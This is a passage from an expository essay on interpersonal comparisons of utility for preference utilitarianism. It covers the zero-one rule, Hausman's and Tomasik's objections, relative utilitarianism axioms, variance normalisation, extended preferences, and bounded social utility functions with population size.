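The second option has more total welfare, so a classical utilitarian would choose it. Harsanyi's formula with equal weights favours the first, because here it adds up the square roots of people's welfare, which gives extra weight to the worse off. Prioritarians recommend this extra weight, and utilitarians reject it.

Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the dispute to what kind of information the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms provide. He and Sen take the axioms to be about how a person ranks lotteries, while a utilitarian needs to know how large her gains and losses are. The missing premise is that people choose between gambles to maximise their expected welfare. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, notes that this assumption, which John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis,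 is not part of expected utility theory.

Harsanyi didn't see what Sen's distinction achieved. He replied that if we use von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities to represent people's interests whenever we choose a policy, then refusing to call them welfare is a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks he was largely right. She tentatively concludes that before decision theory, words like "welfare" were not precise enough to determine whether one gain was twice as large as another, so there may have been no earlier scale, like the one in the table, for Harsanyi's numbers to misrepresent. Harsanyi proposed a way to make the word precise and then showed that utilitarianism, in that sense, follows from his conditions.

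The objection has less force against a preference utilitarian than against a utilitarian who wants to maximise happiness. A preference utilitarian wants to add up strengths of preference, and the risks people will take to get something are a plausible measure of how strongly they want it. But this measure only lets her compare Ana's preferences with each other, and she still has no way to compare them with Ben's.

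### The zero-one rule

If everyone's utilities are bounded, a simple way to choose a common unit is the zero-one rule, which gives each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and best outcome a utility of 1 before adding people's utilities together. If a person's utilities run from a to b, the rule replaces each utility u with (u − a)/(b − a).

Suppose staying at home is the worst outcome for both Ana and Ben, with a utility of 0 for each. The rule divides both people's original numbers by 3. The beach then gets 1 from Ana and 2/3 from Ben, and the mountains get 1/3 from Ana and 1 from Ben, so the beach wins by 5/3 to 4/3. If we first multiply Ben's numbers by 100, the rule divides them by 300 instead, and the totals do not change.

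The rule needs upper and lower bounds on utility, but not a best or worst outcome. If someone's utility for n years of life is n/(n + 1), it never reaches 1, but we can still use 1 as the top of her scale. If her utility is n, it has no upper bound. We could assign a utility of 1 to some very long life, but we could always pick a longer one, and the longer the life we picked, the closer the difference between any two ordinary lives would get to zero. Transforming her utilities to fit a finite range would misrepresent her choices between gambles.

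### The cap on the torture-refuser's claim

The zero-one rule limits how much the person who refuses a second of torture followed by eternal bliss can demand of others. Suppose he is indifferent between ordinary life and eternal bliss preceded by a one-in-a-million chance of a second of torture. If torture followed by bliss is his worst outcome and bliss alone is his best, ordinary life has a utility of 0.999999. Keeping him in ordinary life instead of torturing him is worth 0.999999, and no change to his life can be worth more than 1.

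Suppose we could give eternal bliss to some other people by torturing one man for a second and then giving him bliss too. If we measured everyone's preferences in units of the gain from ordinary life to bliss, he would lose 999,999 units and each of the others would gain 1, so it would take a million of them to outweigh his loss. Under the zero-one rule, which scales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, far fewer may be enough. If ordinary life has a utility of 0.9 for each of the others, each gains 0.1 from bliss, so ten of them gain 1 in total, slightly more than he loses.

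A stronger aversion hardly changes this. If he would be indifferent at a chance of one in a trillion, avoiding the torture is worth 0.999999999999 instead of 0.999999, but the gain from ordinary life to bliss falls from a millionth to a trillionth. Under the rule, a person with an extreme aversion to torture counts as caring very little about everything else, so his claim to any ordinary benefit is tiny.

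His claim can also be much smaller than 1. If his scale includes endless torture, which he dreads a million times as much as the single second, avoiding that second is worth only about a millionth.

If he would refuse the gamble at every probability above 0, he has no real-valued utility function to rescale. We could represent him with an ordered list of utility functions and apply the zero-one rule to the first. Torture-then-bliss would then get 0, while ordinary life and bliss would both get 1. The most he could gain or lose would still be one unit, but his preference for bliss over ordinary life would only break ties.

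Tomasik also wants to stop the refuser from outweighing everyone else, but he treats the aversion as finite and very strong. He notes that few people hold the opposite view, that one second of bliss would be worth endless headaches and nausea. Since extreme preferences are mostly aversions to suffering, he concludes that people like the refuser push us somewhat towards a negative-leaning utilitarianism, which gives more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness.

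Tomasik's approach has no built-in limit on how much one individual's preference can count. If we decide that the refuser's aversion is a million times as strong as an ordinary person's preference, it counts a million times as much, and we can't use the refuser's utility function to check that number. Tomasik considers putting every organism on a scale from 0 to 100 and finds this methodologically cleaner, but he would rather weight preferences by how intense they feel.

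Some of the negative lean remains under the zero-one rule. For the refuser, preventing the torture still counts 999,999 times as much as raising him from ordinary life to bliss. If most people had preferences like his, a preference utilitarian using the rule would put much more effort into preventing torture than into creating bliss. The rule only stops the refuser from having a larger say than someone with milder preferences.

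### Hausman's argument

The usual defence of the zero-one rule is that it treats people fairly. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman instead argued that if a person's welfare is just the satisfaction of her preferences, the rule is the only correct way to compare people's welfare.

Suppose Ana and Ben are each in the worst outcome they can conceive of. Neither has any preferences satisfied, so on the preference view neither can be worse off than the other. This holds even if Ben is in more pain. Pain matters on this view only because people prefer to avoid it, and Ben's ranking of outcomes already takes that into account. Similarly, if both are in their best outcome, both have everything they want. Sevilla explains that a theory based only on choices has to treat them as equally well off, since treating them differently would require other information about them.

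We also need to compare outcomes in the middle, and Hausman thought this was possible only if utilities are bounded. If we know only how people rank sure outcomes, we can't compare Ana's position with Ben's by counting the outcomes below each, because the count depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, and there are infinitely many if we include lotteries. Unbounded utilities don't help, because there is no fixed range in which to locate Ana's outcome. With bounded utilities, we can say that her outcome is three quarters of the way from her worst to her best, and compare that with Ben's position on his own scale.

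The argument is more convincing for the worst outcomes than for the best. Two empty glasses contain the same amount of water, but two full glasses may not, because one may be larger. Similarly, Ben's best outcome might satisfy stronger preferences than Ana's. Hausman answers that if welfare is only the extent to which a person's preferences are satisfied, nothing corresponds to the size of the glass. A preference utilitarian who thinks that some people want things more strongly than others must explain what this strength is, since it can't be a position on a person's own scale.

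Hausman meant this as an argument against the preference view. He thought the zero-one rule's comparisons were often unacceptable. For example, a person who can imagine greater bliss counts as worse off than someone in the same circumstances with less imagination. He also thought that few people's preferences come close to fitting a bounded utility function. If the preference view commits us to the rule, and the rule gives the wrong answers, we should conclude that welfare is something other than preference satisfaction.

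Weintraub divides Hausman's argument into three premises in a 1996 reply that shares the main title of Hausman's paper, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*.

1. The zero-one rule is the only way to compare the satisfaction of different people's preferences.
2. The rule is unfair.
3. If a theory of welfare doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people, we should reject it.

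Weintraub argues that Hausman fails to establish the first premise, and that the third would count against other plausible theories of welfare. Hedonism, which identifies welfare with pleasure and the absence of pain, seems to be one of them. As Sevilla points out, nobody has direct access to anyone else's pleasures and pains, and there is still no generally accepted way to compare them.

If Weintraub is right about the first premise, preference utilitarians can keep their theory of welfare and look for another way to compare people's welfare. But they can no longer argue that their theory requires the zero-one rule, so they would need a different reason to use it.

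### Relative utilitarianism

Economists have added axioms to Harsanyi's in search of reasons to give everyone's utilities the same range. Under the view they call relative utilitarianism, we should rescale everyone's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then add them.

Karni and Weymark need only one further axiom, Impartiality. They measure how strongly a person prefers one lottery to another by the difference between the lotteries' utilities on her zero-one scale. For example, suppose Ana finds the beach as good as an 80% chance of her best outcome and the mountains as good as a 60% chance, with her worst outcome otherwise. Her preference for the beach then has a strength of 0.2. Under Impartiality, if two people have equally strong but opposite preferences between two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent, the lotteries are equally good overall.

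The axiom makes all the weights equal.

1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the overall ranking is a weighted sum of the zero-one utilities.
2. For any two people, we can find lotteries p and q such that one prefers p, the other prefers q with the same strength d, and everyone else is indifferent. The assumption that people's preferences differ enough guarantees this.
3. By Impartiality, p and q are equally good overall. If the two people's weights are w₁ and w₂, then w₁d − w₂d = 0, so w₁ = w₂.

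The equal ranges come from the way Karni and Weymark measure strength of preference. If we measured Ben's strength of preference from 0 to 100 and Ana's from 0 to 1, the same argument would still give the two scales equal weight, so Ben would count 100 times as much. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure is a moral choice. It treats people "as if they all have the same capacities for achieving well-being". They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity rests on an ethical principle and that science cannot demonstrate it.

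Other moral choices would give other scales. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes Fleurbaey and Zuber's scale, which makes everyone's marginal utility the same at a poverty line.

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) starts from Arrow's impossibility theorem and arrives at the zero-one scale. Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's preferences into an overall ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the overall ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Learning how people rank gambles doesn't remove the problem, since Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds if everyone satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

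The zero-one rule violates Arrow's condition because it compares the two options with each person's best and worst outcomes. Dhillon and Mertens weakened Arrow's axioms, mainly so that the overall ranking could depend on how strong people's preferences are, and proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weaker axioms.

Börgers and Choo use simpler axioms, which make it easier to see how the weights become equal. They ask how much of Ana's chance of her best outcome a planner would give up to increase Ben's chance of his by a small amount. Each person's chance of their worst outcome changes to offset the change in their chance of their best, and nobody else is affected. This gives the planner's exchange rate between Ana and Ben. Börgers and Choo add three axioms to Harsanyi's conditions, all about how this rate changes when people's preferences change.

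- Separability: the rate depends only on Ana's and Ben's preferences. The planner therefore can't give Ben extra weight because his tastes are unlike everyone else's.
- Invariance: an outcome is redundant if every person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the remaining outcomes. If people change their minds only about redundant outcomes, which remain redundant, the rate stays the same.
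- Anonymity: the planner treats everyone symmetrically.

Invariance is the axiom that does most to force everyone's utilities to have the same range. Suppose everyone finds a museum trip as good as some gamble over other holidays. Ana then comes to like museums less, so she now finds the trip only as good as a worse gamble. Under Invariance, the planner can't change her weight because of this. Börgers and Choo prove that, if there are enough outcomes and the axioms apply to a wide enough range of preferences, each person's weight on the zero-one scale must stay the same whatever she wants. Anonymity then makes everyone's weight equal.

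Someone who thinks that people with stronger preferences should count for more will reject Invariance or Anonymity. Börgers and Choo say that the moral plausibility of their axioms is irrelevant to their question, which is what a planner's choices reveal about how he compares people.

These results assume that everyone agrees on the probabilities. If people's beliefs differ, they can agree on a choice for incompatible reasons, as when two people both favour a duel because each expects to win. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) restricts the Pareto condition to avoid endorsing such choices. Its axioms lead to a rule that averages people's beliefs and adds up their utilities after scaling each person's utilities to the same range.

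We also have to decide which outcomes set the ends of each person's scale. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) illustrates this with a case adapted from Pearce. A kindergarten has five children. Under option X, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option Y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured.

If the scale covers only X and Y, each of the four children gives X a utility of 1 and Y a utility of 0, and the fifth child does the reverse, so X wins by 4 to 1. Y can win if the scale also covers outcomes in which one of the four dies. For example, each of them might give dying a utility of 0, 1,000 toys a utility of 0.999 and 1,001 toys a utility of 1. If the cure has a utility of 0.9 for the fifth child, X still gets 4, but Y gets 4 × 0.999 + 0.9 = 4.896.

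Peitler and Schlag show that axioms can support either scale. Both sets of axioms require the overall ranking to satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and the Pareto condition, and to treat people anonymously. If we keep Arrow's ban on using preferences about unavailable outcomes, but let the ranking of two options depend on what else is available, the scale runs from each person's worst available outcome to her best. If we instead let unavailable outcomes matter and require the ranking to stay the same when the available options change, the scale covers all possible outcomes. In both cases, redundant outcomes make no difference. The deaths of the other four children matter in the second version because each child finds her own death worse than anything she could get from X or Y.

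The second scale gives the better answer in the kindergarten case and is closer to Hausman's, which covers everything a person has conceived of. But it requires us to say which outcomes are possible. Karni and Weymark concede that adding an outcome that one person likes best can reverse the overall ranking of two other outcomes, even if nobody has any chance of getting the added one.

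## Whether equal ranges give people equal weight

Under the zero-one rule, the difference between a person's worst and best outcomes always counts as 1, whatever those outcomes are. Tomasik tests this with an agent that has only two possible outcomes, eating 62 cookies or eating 63. It prefers 63, so 62 is scored 0 and 63 is scored 1. He compares it with someone who will either enjoy a fulfilling life or suffer many days of torture and then die. The extra cookie and the escape from torture both count as 1. If saving the person from torture meant that two such agents each lost a cookie, the rule would require letting the torture go ahead.

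If the cookie-eater is an ordinary human, Hausman can reply that his scale covers everything a person has conceived of, and a human can conceive of much worse things than missing a cookie. Suppose 63 cookies is the best outcome on her scale and torture the worst, and she would accept at most a one-in-a-billion chance of torture to get the 63rd cookie. That cookie then counts for a billionth of the range of her scale, and it takes a billion such cookies to match one escape from torture.

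The reply doesn't help with an agent that really has only two possible outcomes. A defender of the rule can say that everything this agent cares about depends on the cookie, just as everything the other person cares about depends on avoiding torture. Tomasik would answer that the agent may not care very much about anything.

How damaging this is depends on what the rule is for. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three views that a user of such a rule might hold. She might think that the distance between best and worst outcomes is the same for everyone. She might think that the distances differ but that fairness requires us to ignore this, so that a "utility monster" with extremely strong preferences can't control every decision. Or she might think that there is no fact about how the distances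 compare, and that people need a common scale only to reach an equitable agreement.

The cookie case is strong evidence against the first claim. Someone who makes the second can admit that the torture matters more, but a preference utilitarian who wants to satisfy preferences as far as possible then needs a reason to ignore the difference. The third claim conflicts with comparisons that almost everyone accepts. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) describe a man whose $5 donation gives a child in a malarial region a mosquito net. The man loses far less than the child can expect to gain, and Greaves and Lederman think a theory of well-being that denies all such facts is implausible.

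### Strong preferences that shrink all the others

The person who refuses a second of torture followed by eternal bliss has the opposite problem to the cookie-eater. Suppose all his ordinary outcomes have utilities above 0.999999, and his town must choose between a playground and a car park. The choice changes his utility by less than 0.000001. If it changes his neighbour's by 0.1, her preference counts more than 100,000 times as much as his.

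He might give up as many evenings to campaign for the playground as she gives up to campaign against it. This doesn't help him, because the value of his evenings shrinks along with the value of the playground.

A man who dreads torture intensely has almost no influence over the decisions his town actually makes, because nearly all of his influence goes to avoiding torture and towns rarely vote on that. A defender of equal ranges can say that his total influence still equals everyone else's. He loses influence over other decisions because his neighbours dread torture less than he does. If a neighbour dreaded it as much, her other preferences would also get less weight, and neither of them would lose influence to the other.

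He could also regain his influence by hiding his aversion. But according to the online post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every method of rescaling and adding utilities that respects the Pareto principle gives someone a reason to lie, unless one person is a dictator, so this is only a weak objection to the zero-one rule in particular.

Peitler and Schlag give an example where shrinking seems to be an advantage. A firm sells to equal numbers of students and adults. If it can charge them different prices, students pay $20 and adults pay $35. Otherwise everyone pays $30. Economists measure the benefit to buyers by consumer surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they do pay. A single price reduces the students' surplus by $7,500 and raises the adults' by $18,750, so total surplus in dollars is higher with a single price.

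If the product were free, the adults would have a surplus of $245,000 and the students $40,000. On scales from 0 for no surplus to 1 for these maximums, a single price lowers the students from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults from 0.25 to about 0.33. The zero-one rule therefore favours separate prices. Adding up dollars would be easier to defend if the adults compensated the students, but they usually don't.

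The shrinking is harder to defend when it comes from a preference about something nobody can affect. A man and a woman might have the same preferences about everything on Earth, but the woman might also want the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd. If she cares about this nine times as much as about everything else put together, it takes up 0.9 of her scale and everything else takes up 0.1. An ice cream worth 0.01 to him is then worth only 0.001 to her.

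Nobody can change the number of stars, so the two of them make the same choices in every situation they will face. Yet under the zero-one rule, he gets whatever they compete for. This puts him in the position of the utility monster, even though she has the extra preference.

### Which outcomes belong on the scale

If we leave the stars off her scale because nobody can affect them, we need a general rule for deciding which outcomes to include.

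If a person's scale covers every outcome she has thought of, her influence depends on her imagination. Suppose the choice between the beach and the mountains covers 0.2 of Ana's scale. She then reads about a disease far worse than anything she had considered. Her new scale starts at the disease, and her old scale fits into its top tenth, so the choice of holiday now covers only 0.02. She wants the beach as much as she did before, but her preference counts a tenth as much. People could gain influence by avoiding descriptions of terrible outcomes, and reduce their opponents' influence by describing such outcomes to them.

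One reply is to use the preferences people would have if they had considered every possible outcome. Many preference utilitarians already count such idealised preferences, though Tomasik warns that different ways of idealising may give very different results. The possible outcomes would also include endless torture. Suppose one person would accept up to a one-in-a-million chance of it to exchange her ordinary life for the best possible one, and another would accept only one in ten million. If their preferences are otherwise alike, the first has ten times as much influence over playgrounds, and it seems odd for their attitudes to endless torture to decide this.

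Each person's range could instead include only the outcomes available in the present choice, similar to a rule the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed for comparing moral theories. The torture-refuser then counts fully in the playground decision, because torture isn't one of the town's options, and the stars no longer matter. But with only two options, the rule becomes a majority vote, as it did for the kindergarten children. The problem from the cookie case then arises among ordinary people, because a driver who slightly prefers the car park counts as much as a child with nowhere else to play.

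Majority votes can also form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that rescaling separately for each decision leads to cycles like this, whether we equalise the range or some other statistic. They think an even more important problem is that such methods can't treat a decision as mattering more to one person than to another.

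Adding an option that nobody wants can change the result too. In the table, Ana prefers the beach and Ben prefers the mountains. The last two rows add camping as an option, and their utilities come from an example in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017).

| Ana's view of camping | Ana's utilities: beach, mountains, camping | Ben's utilities: beach, mountains, camping | Totals: beach, mountains, camping |
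|---|---|---|---|
| Not available | 1, 0, – | 0, 1, – | 1, 1, – |
| As bad as the mountains | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1, 0 | 4/3, 1, 0 |
| Worse than the mountains | 1, 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1, 0 | 4/3, 3/2, 0 |

Without camping, the beach and the mountains tie. Adding camping breaks the tie in favor of the beach if Ana thinks camping is as bad as the mountains, and in favor of the mountains if she thinks it is worse. Both people would rather go to the beach than go camping, so they will never choose camping.

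*Quantifying Inefficiency* credits Arrow with noticing this sensitivity in 1951. Its inefficiency measure avoids the problem by setting each person's scale using only the Pareto frontier, the options where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Camping isn't on the frontier because the beach is better for both Ana and Ben. But an option that is wonderful for Ben and terrible for Ana would be on the frontier, and could stretch their scales even if they never chose it.

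Peitler and Schlag use an example from Sen to defend letting the choice between two options depend on what else is available. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one if there are two. The second apple matters because taking one no longer deprives anyone else. It is hard to give a similar reason why the availability of camping should affect the choice between the beach and the mountains.

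If we fix the scales using all possible outcomes, adding camping to the available options no longer changes anything. But the last two rows differ only in what Ana thinks of camping, and that difference would still matter if they couldn't go.

### Simple organisms

The zero-one rule treats a bacterium's range as equal to a human's. Suppose a bacterium's best outcome is plenty of food and its worst is death. Curing one patient of an infection can kill billions of bacteria, so a doctor who followed the rule and counted the bacteria's preferences would let the patient die. Tomasik worries that plants and bacteria would dominate the calculation if we gave no extra weight to more capable brains.

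Bacteria don't give us enough choices between gambles to construct a utility function, and one obvious reply is that they have no preferences at all. But Tomasik doubts that there is a sharp line between things that have preferences and things that don't. He would give even a thermostat some tiny weight, though he thinks ten million thwarted thermostats are probably less bad than one mouse shivering for 30 seconds.

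The zero-one rule cannot assign such tiny weights. If we count the thermostat at all, it counts as much as the mouse. If we draw a line somewhere among the insects, one species counts as much as humans and a slightly simpler one counts for nothing.

We could multiply each creature's utilities by a weight that depends on its brain. The weights would come from a theory of which brains matter more, and equal ranges would no longer determine how much anyone counts. A defender of equal ranges who accepts different weights for different species also has to explain why two humans could never have different weights.

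### Weighting preferences by how they feel

Tomasik proposes weighting preferences by how intensely the individual feels them. He compares a decision to an election among the parts of a brain. If 55% of the votes favour staying up to answer a comment and 45% favour going to sleep, the preference is weak. Pulling a hand out of scalding water wins by a landslide, with many more neurons sending strong votes, so that preference counts for much more. This gives the answers he wants in the earlier cases, where escaping torture outweighs a cookie and a human outweighs a bacterium. The torture-refuser's preference about the playground also keeps its weight, because his dread of torture doesn't make his other feelings weaker.

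But nobody knows how to count the votes. We would have to decide which parts of the brain take part and how to compare brains of different sizes and designs. Economists have a more practical measure of strength, which is how much people would pay, but Tomasik points out that this measure gives the most weight to the rich.

A deeper difficulty is that people's feelings can conflict with their preferences. Tomasik quotes Adam Smith's remark that a man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would not sleep tonight, but would snore through the ruin of a hundred million people he had never seen. Yet if he had to choose, he might well give up his finger to save them. Weighting by feeling would overrule that choice, which looks more like hedonism than preference utilitarianism.

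Tomasik recognises this and describes counting the parts of a brain as a blend of the two views. He imagines someone who won't accept a kick in the knee in exchange for a trip to an amusement park, although her neurons would on the whole accept the trade. He is inclined not to force her, but he feels sorry for the neurons that miss out on the rides.

Greaves and Lederman mention another possibility, which is to treat strength of preference as a basic fact that we can compare between people. We do say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. They think this approach is promising but hardly explored by philosophers. Its defenders would still have to explain how we can tell which child wants the ice cream more when both would make the same choices.

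### Equalising the variance

Other methods also use only the information in people's utility functions but equalise something other than the range. In 1970, Sen suggested setting each person's worst option at 0 and making the utilities of all her options add up to 1. He used this method to show that the zero-one rule has no special claim to fairness.

Suppose Ana's zero-one utilities for three options are 1, 0.9 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 0.1 and 1. Under the zero-one rule, each option has a total of 1, so they all tie. Under Sen's alternative, we divide Ana's utilities by 1.9 and Ben's by 1.1. The totals become about 0.53, 0.57 and 0.91, and Ben's favourite wins easily because this rule gives him more weight for liking only one of the options.

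Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the best method is to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. To do this, we subtract her mean utility from each of her utilities and divide by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The variance depends on all the outcomes, while the range depends only on the best and worst.

An average depends on how much weight each outcome gets. Suppose Ana has two kinds of outcome, with utilities of 0 and 1, and we weight them equally. Ben, a milder version of the torture-refuser, has a terrible outcome at 0 and two ordinary kinds of outcome at 0.98 and 1, which share the remaining weight equally.

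| Method | Ana's worst to best | Ben's ordinary difference | Ben's worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Equal variance, terrible outcome has a weight of 1 in 100 | 2 | 0.20 | 10.1 |
| Equal variance, terrible outcome has a weight of 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 1.99 | 99.5 |

If the terrible outcome has very little weight, Ben has almost as much say as Ana on ordinary matters, but escaping that outcome then counts about 50 times as much for him as anything can count for her. No method of rescaling can both limit his largest claim and protect his everyday influence. Ben's choices between gambles show that the terrible outcome matters 50 times as much to him as his ordinary difference, and rescaling multiplies both by the same number.

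The weights matter a great deal, and it isn't clear where they should come from. If we use a person's current beliefs about what might happen, her influence changes whenever she learns something. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues instead use the probabilities she would assign before having any evidence. These can differ from person to person, so a single set has to apply to everyone. They point out that anyone who combines different people's preferences already has to assume shared probabilities, but under their method the choice also affects how much each person counts.

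Their main argument starts from a principle of "equal say", which they make precise in two ways. With suitable further assumptions, the first version can support equalising the variance, the range or a third measure of spread. The second can support equalising the variance or a fourth measure. They tentatively prefer the variance because it is the only measure that both versions can support. This advantage is modest, since the first version can also support the range. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that a joint search with the same three philosophers found no clear winner.

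### Preferring to be someone else

Harsanyi also proposed a way to compare people's gains using preferences alone. Greaves and Lederman explain it with two diners, Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Makena might also prefer being herself and eating meat to being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish. This is an extended preference, because it covers who she is as well as what happens. If her extended preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, a single utility function represents them and covers both people's lives.

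This would handle the cookie case. Suppose someone imagines having an equal chance of being the cookie-eater or the person facing torture. She can either secure the 63rd cookie if she turns out to be the cookie-eater, or prevent the torture if she turns out to be the person facing it. She would surely prevent the torture, so preventing it makes the larger difference on her scale.

Some philosophers doubt that extended preferences make sense, since Makena couldn't possibly be Laurence. Greaves and Lederman answer with an example from John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket before realising that he was the one spilling it. He already knew that someone was making a mess, and then learned that he was that person. If people can have beliefs about which person they are, they can have preferences about it too. Matthew Adler instead treats Makena's extended preference as a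 judgement that she is better off than Laurence. Greaves and Lederman object that this approach no longer explains comparisons of well-being in terms of preferences, which was the purpose of the method.

The more serious problem is that people's extended preferences differ. In an example that Greaves and Lederman take from Broome, Olga values understanding more than money, and Neil does the opposite. Harsanyi thought they would agree if we described each life in full, including the causes of each person's tastes, but the upbringing that made Olga value academic life also makes her prefer being an academic with academic tastes to being a banker with a banker's tastes. Neil has the reverse preference, so we don't know whose scale to use.

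Combining everyone's extended preferences can produce a contradiction. Let W and Z be two ways the world could be.

1. Olga and Neil each prefer W to Z for themselves. On the preference view, each is therefore better off in W.
2. Everyone, including Olga and Neil, would rather be Olga in Z than Neil in W. Everyone would also rather be Neil in Z than Olga in W. If a ranking of well-being has to respect unanimous preferences, it must agree.
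3. Olga in W is then better off than Olga in Z, who is better off than Neil in W, who is better off than Neil in Z, who is better off than Olga in W.

To break the circle, we could require everyone to accept Neil's preferences about his own life when they imagine being Neil. Ordinary rationality doesn't require this, and Greaves and Lederman think every way of dealing with the problem has serious drawbacks. If we don't impose the requirement, the resulting ranking can conflict with what people want for themselves. We could impose it by saying that rational preferences never contradict the facts about who is better off. But people can still disagree about whether they would rather be Olga or Neil, and in a large population almost every comparison between two people will have someone on each side, so hardly any comparisons would hold.

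The remaining option is to insist that everyone's rational preferences match the facts about well-being exactly. This removes the disagreement but makes the theory circular, because which life is better then depends on which preferences are rational, and vice versa. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, then defining rational people as those with true beliefs about mathematics. They recommend giving up extended preferences as a basis for comparing people.

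### Sharing power

The post *VNM expected utility theory* argues that putting a group's utilities on the same scale and adding them divides up decision-making power among its members, not welfare, because Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities represent decisions. When a group chooses a charity to support, for example, its members' own welfare may not be at stake. The post suggests holding the mean and variance of each person's reported utilities fixed over many decisions, so that nobody can win every time by reporting enormous numbers. It notes that this doesn't ensure the same fairness in a single decision.

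If the aim is to share power, the cookie case is much less troubling. In an election, a voter with a mild preference gets the same vote as someone whose life depends on the result, and many people think that is fair. The torture-refuser still has a complaint, because he has almost no power over the decisions his town actually makes. A preference utilitarian also needs more than a fair division of power, because she claims that the right act is the one that best satisfies people's preferences, and a fair vote can produce a result that satisfies them badly.

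She can't get a common unit from bargaining theory either. Tomasik cites the game theorist Ken Binmore, who points out that players can't gain bargaining power by measuring their utility on a different scale, just as a physicist can't warm a room by switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The result of a bargain depends on what each side can do and what it would accept, so we can predict the result without knowing whose preferences are stronger.

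### What choices between gambles leave out

Suppose two sisters would make the same choice between any two lotteries, but one feels every joy and disappointment ten times as strongly. The same utility function represents both of them. As with Ana and Ben, we can't learn from their choices which sister wants a holiday more, because each compares only her own outcomes when she chooses. The zero-one rule gives the sisters equal weight whether or not their feelings are equally strong.

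The bound means there is a limit to the risks a person would take for any prize. That limit is also relative to her other preferences, so bounded utilities don't supply the missing fact.

In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) describes a related ambiguity. If we double everyone's utilities, the new numbers could mean that everyone is twice as well off, or that everyone is as well off as before and we have halved the unit. Nebel replaces the numbers with the levels of well-being they are supposed to represent, so his framework can express the difference between the two cases. It can also express the difference between the sisters, if their levels of well-being are comparable, but we would still need evidence from outside their choices to know that the difference exists.

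## Bounded utilities and the number of people

The zero-one rule limits how much one person can add to a total, but not the number of people. If n people all get their best outcomes, the total is n. So if the population could be any size, a preference utilitarian who ranks lotteries by their expected total has an unbounded utility function, even though each person's utility function is bounded.

### A bound on each person but not on the total

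Suppose we toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, 2ⁿ people will live, each with a utility of 1. The expected total utility is infinite, so this is a St. Petersburg lottery, even though nobody's utility exceeds 1. Someone who ranks lotteries by expected total utility prefers this lottery to every population it could produce, just as Lin, in the example from Russell and Isaacs, prefers her ticket to every prize.

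Pascal's mugger can also exploit the number of people. In a version Kosonen discusses, the mugger promises to help orphans in another dimension, so a bound on Pascal's own utility doesn't protect him. If each orphan adds the same amount to the total, a large enough number of orphans will make Pascal pay.

The zero point made no difference with a fixed population, but it also matters when our choice affects who exists. On the zero-one scale, a life with a utility of 0.01 may be close to the worst that person can imagine, yet creating it raises the total, and a hundred such lives count as much as one person's best outcome. As Kosonen notes, total utilitarianism needs a meaningful zero, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't supply one. We could choose a neutral point for each person, say 0.5, and count only the distance above or below it. The total would then have no lower limit either,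 and choosing the neutral point would be a further moral decision.

### A bounded function of the total

One remedy is to apply a bounded function to the total, T. Social utility could be T/(T + 1), which increases with T but never reaches 1. We would still rank outcomes by their totals, but rank lotteries by their expected social utility. The population lottery then scores about 0.764 and four people for certain scores 0.8, so a planner who uses this function would prefer the four people.

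Kosonen shows that this remedy conflicts with ex ante Pareto, Harsanyi's condition that the overall ranking respect unanimous preferences between lotteries. For example, suppose Ana and Ben can either get a sure 0.45 each or have a fair coin flipped, in which case both get 1 on heads and 0 on tails.

| Option | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Expected social utility |
|---|---|---|---|
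| Lottery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.333 |
| Sure option | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9/1.9 = 0.474 |

Ana and Ben both prefer the lottery. The planner chooses the sure option, which is worse for both of them.

This is because, by Harsanyi's theorem, the planner satisfies ex ante Pareto only if her utility function is a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's plus a constant, and T/(T + 1) does not have that form. Relaxing the axioms for the planner may not help. Statewise dominance is the principle that an option is better if it is sure to turn out better, and Cibinel notes that, given some weak assumptions, we can derive the weighted sum from this principle and ex ante Pareto.

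With a weighted sum, only each person's expected utility matters, but with T/(T + 1) it also matters whether people win together. Kosonen compares a coin toss that gives both people 1 or both 0 with one that gives 1 to one person and 0 to the other. Each person has an even chance of getting 1 in both cases, but the first toss scores 0.333 and the second 0.5. The planner would still prefer the second if we cut its prize to 0.9, even though it would then be worse than the first for both people.

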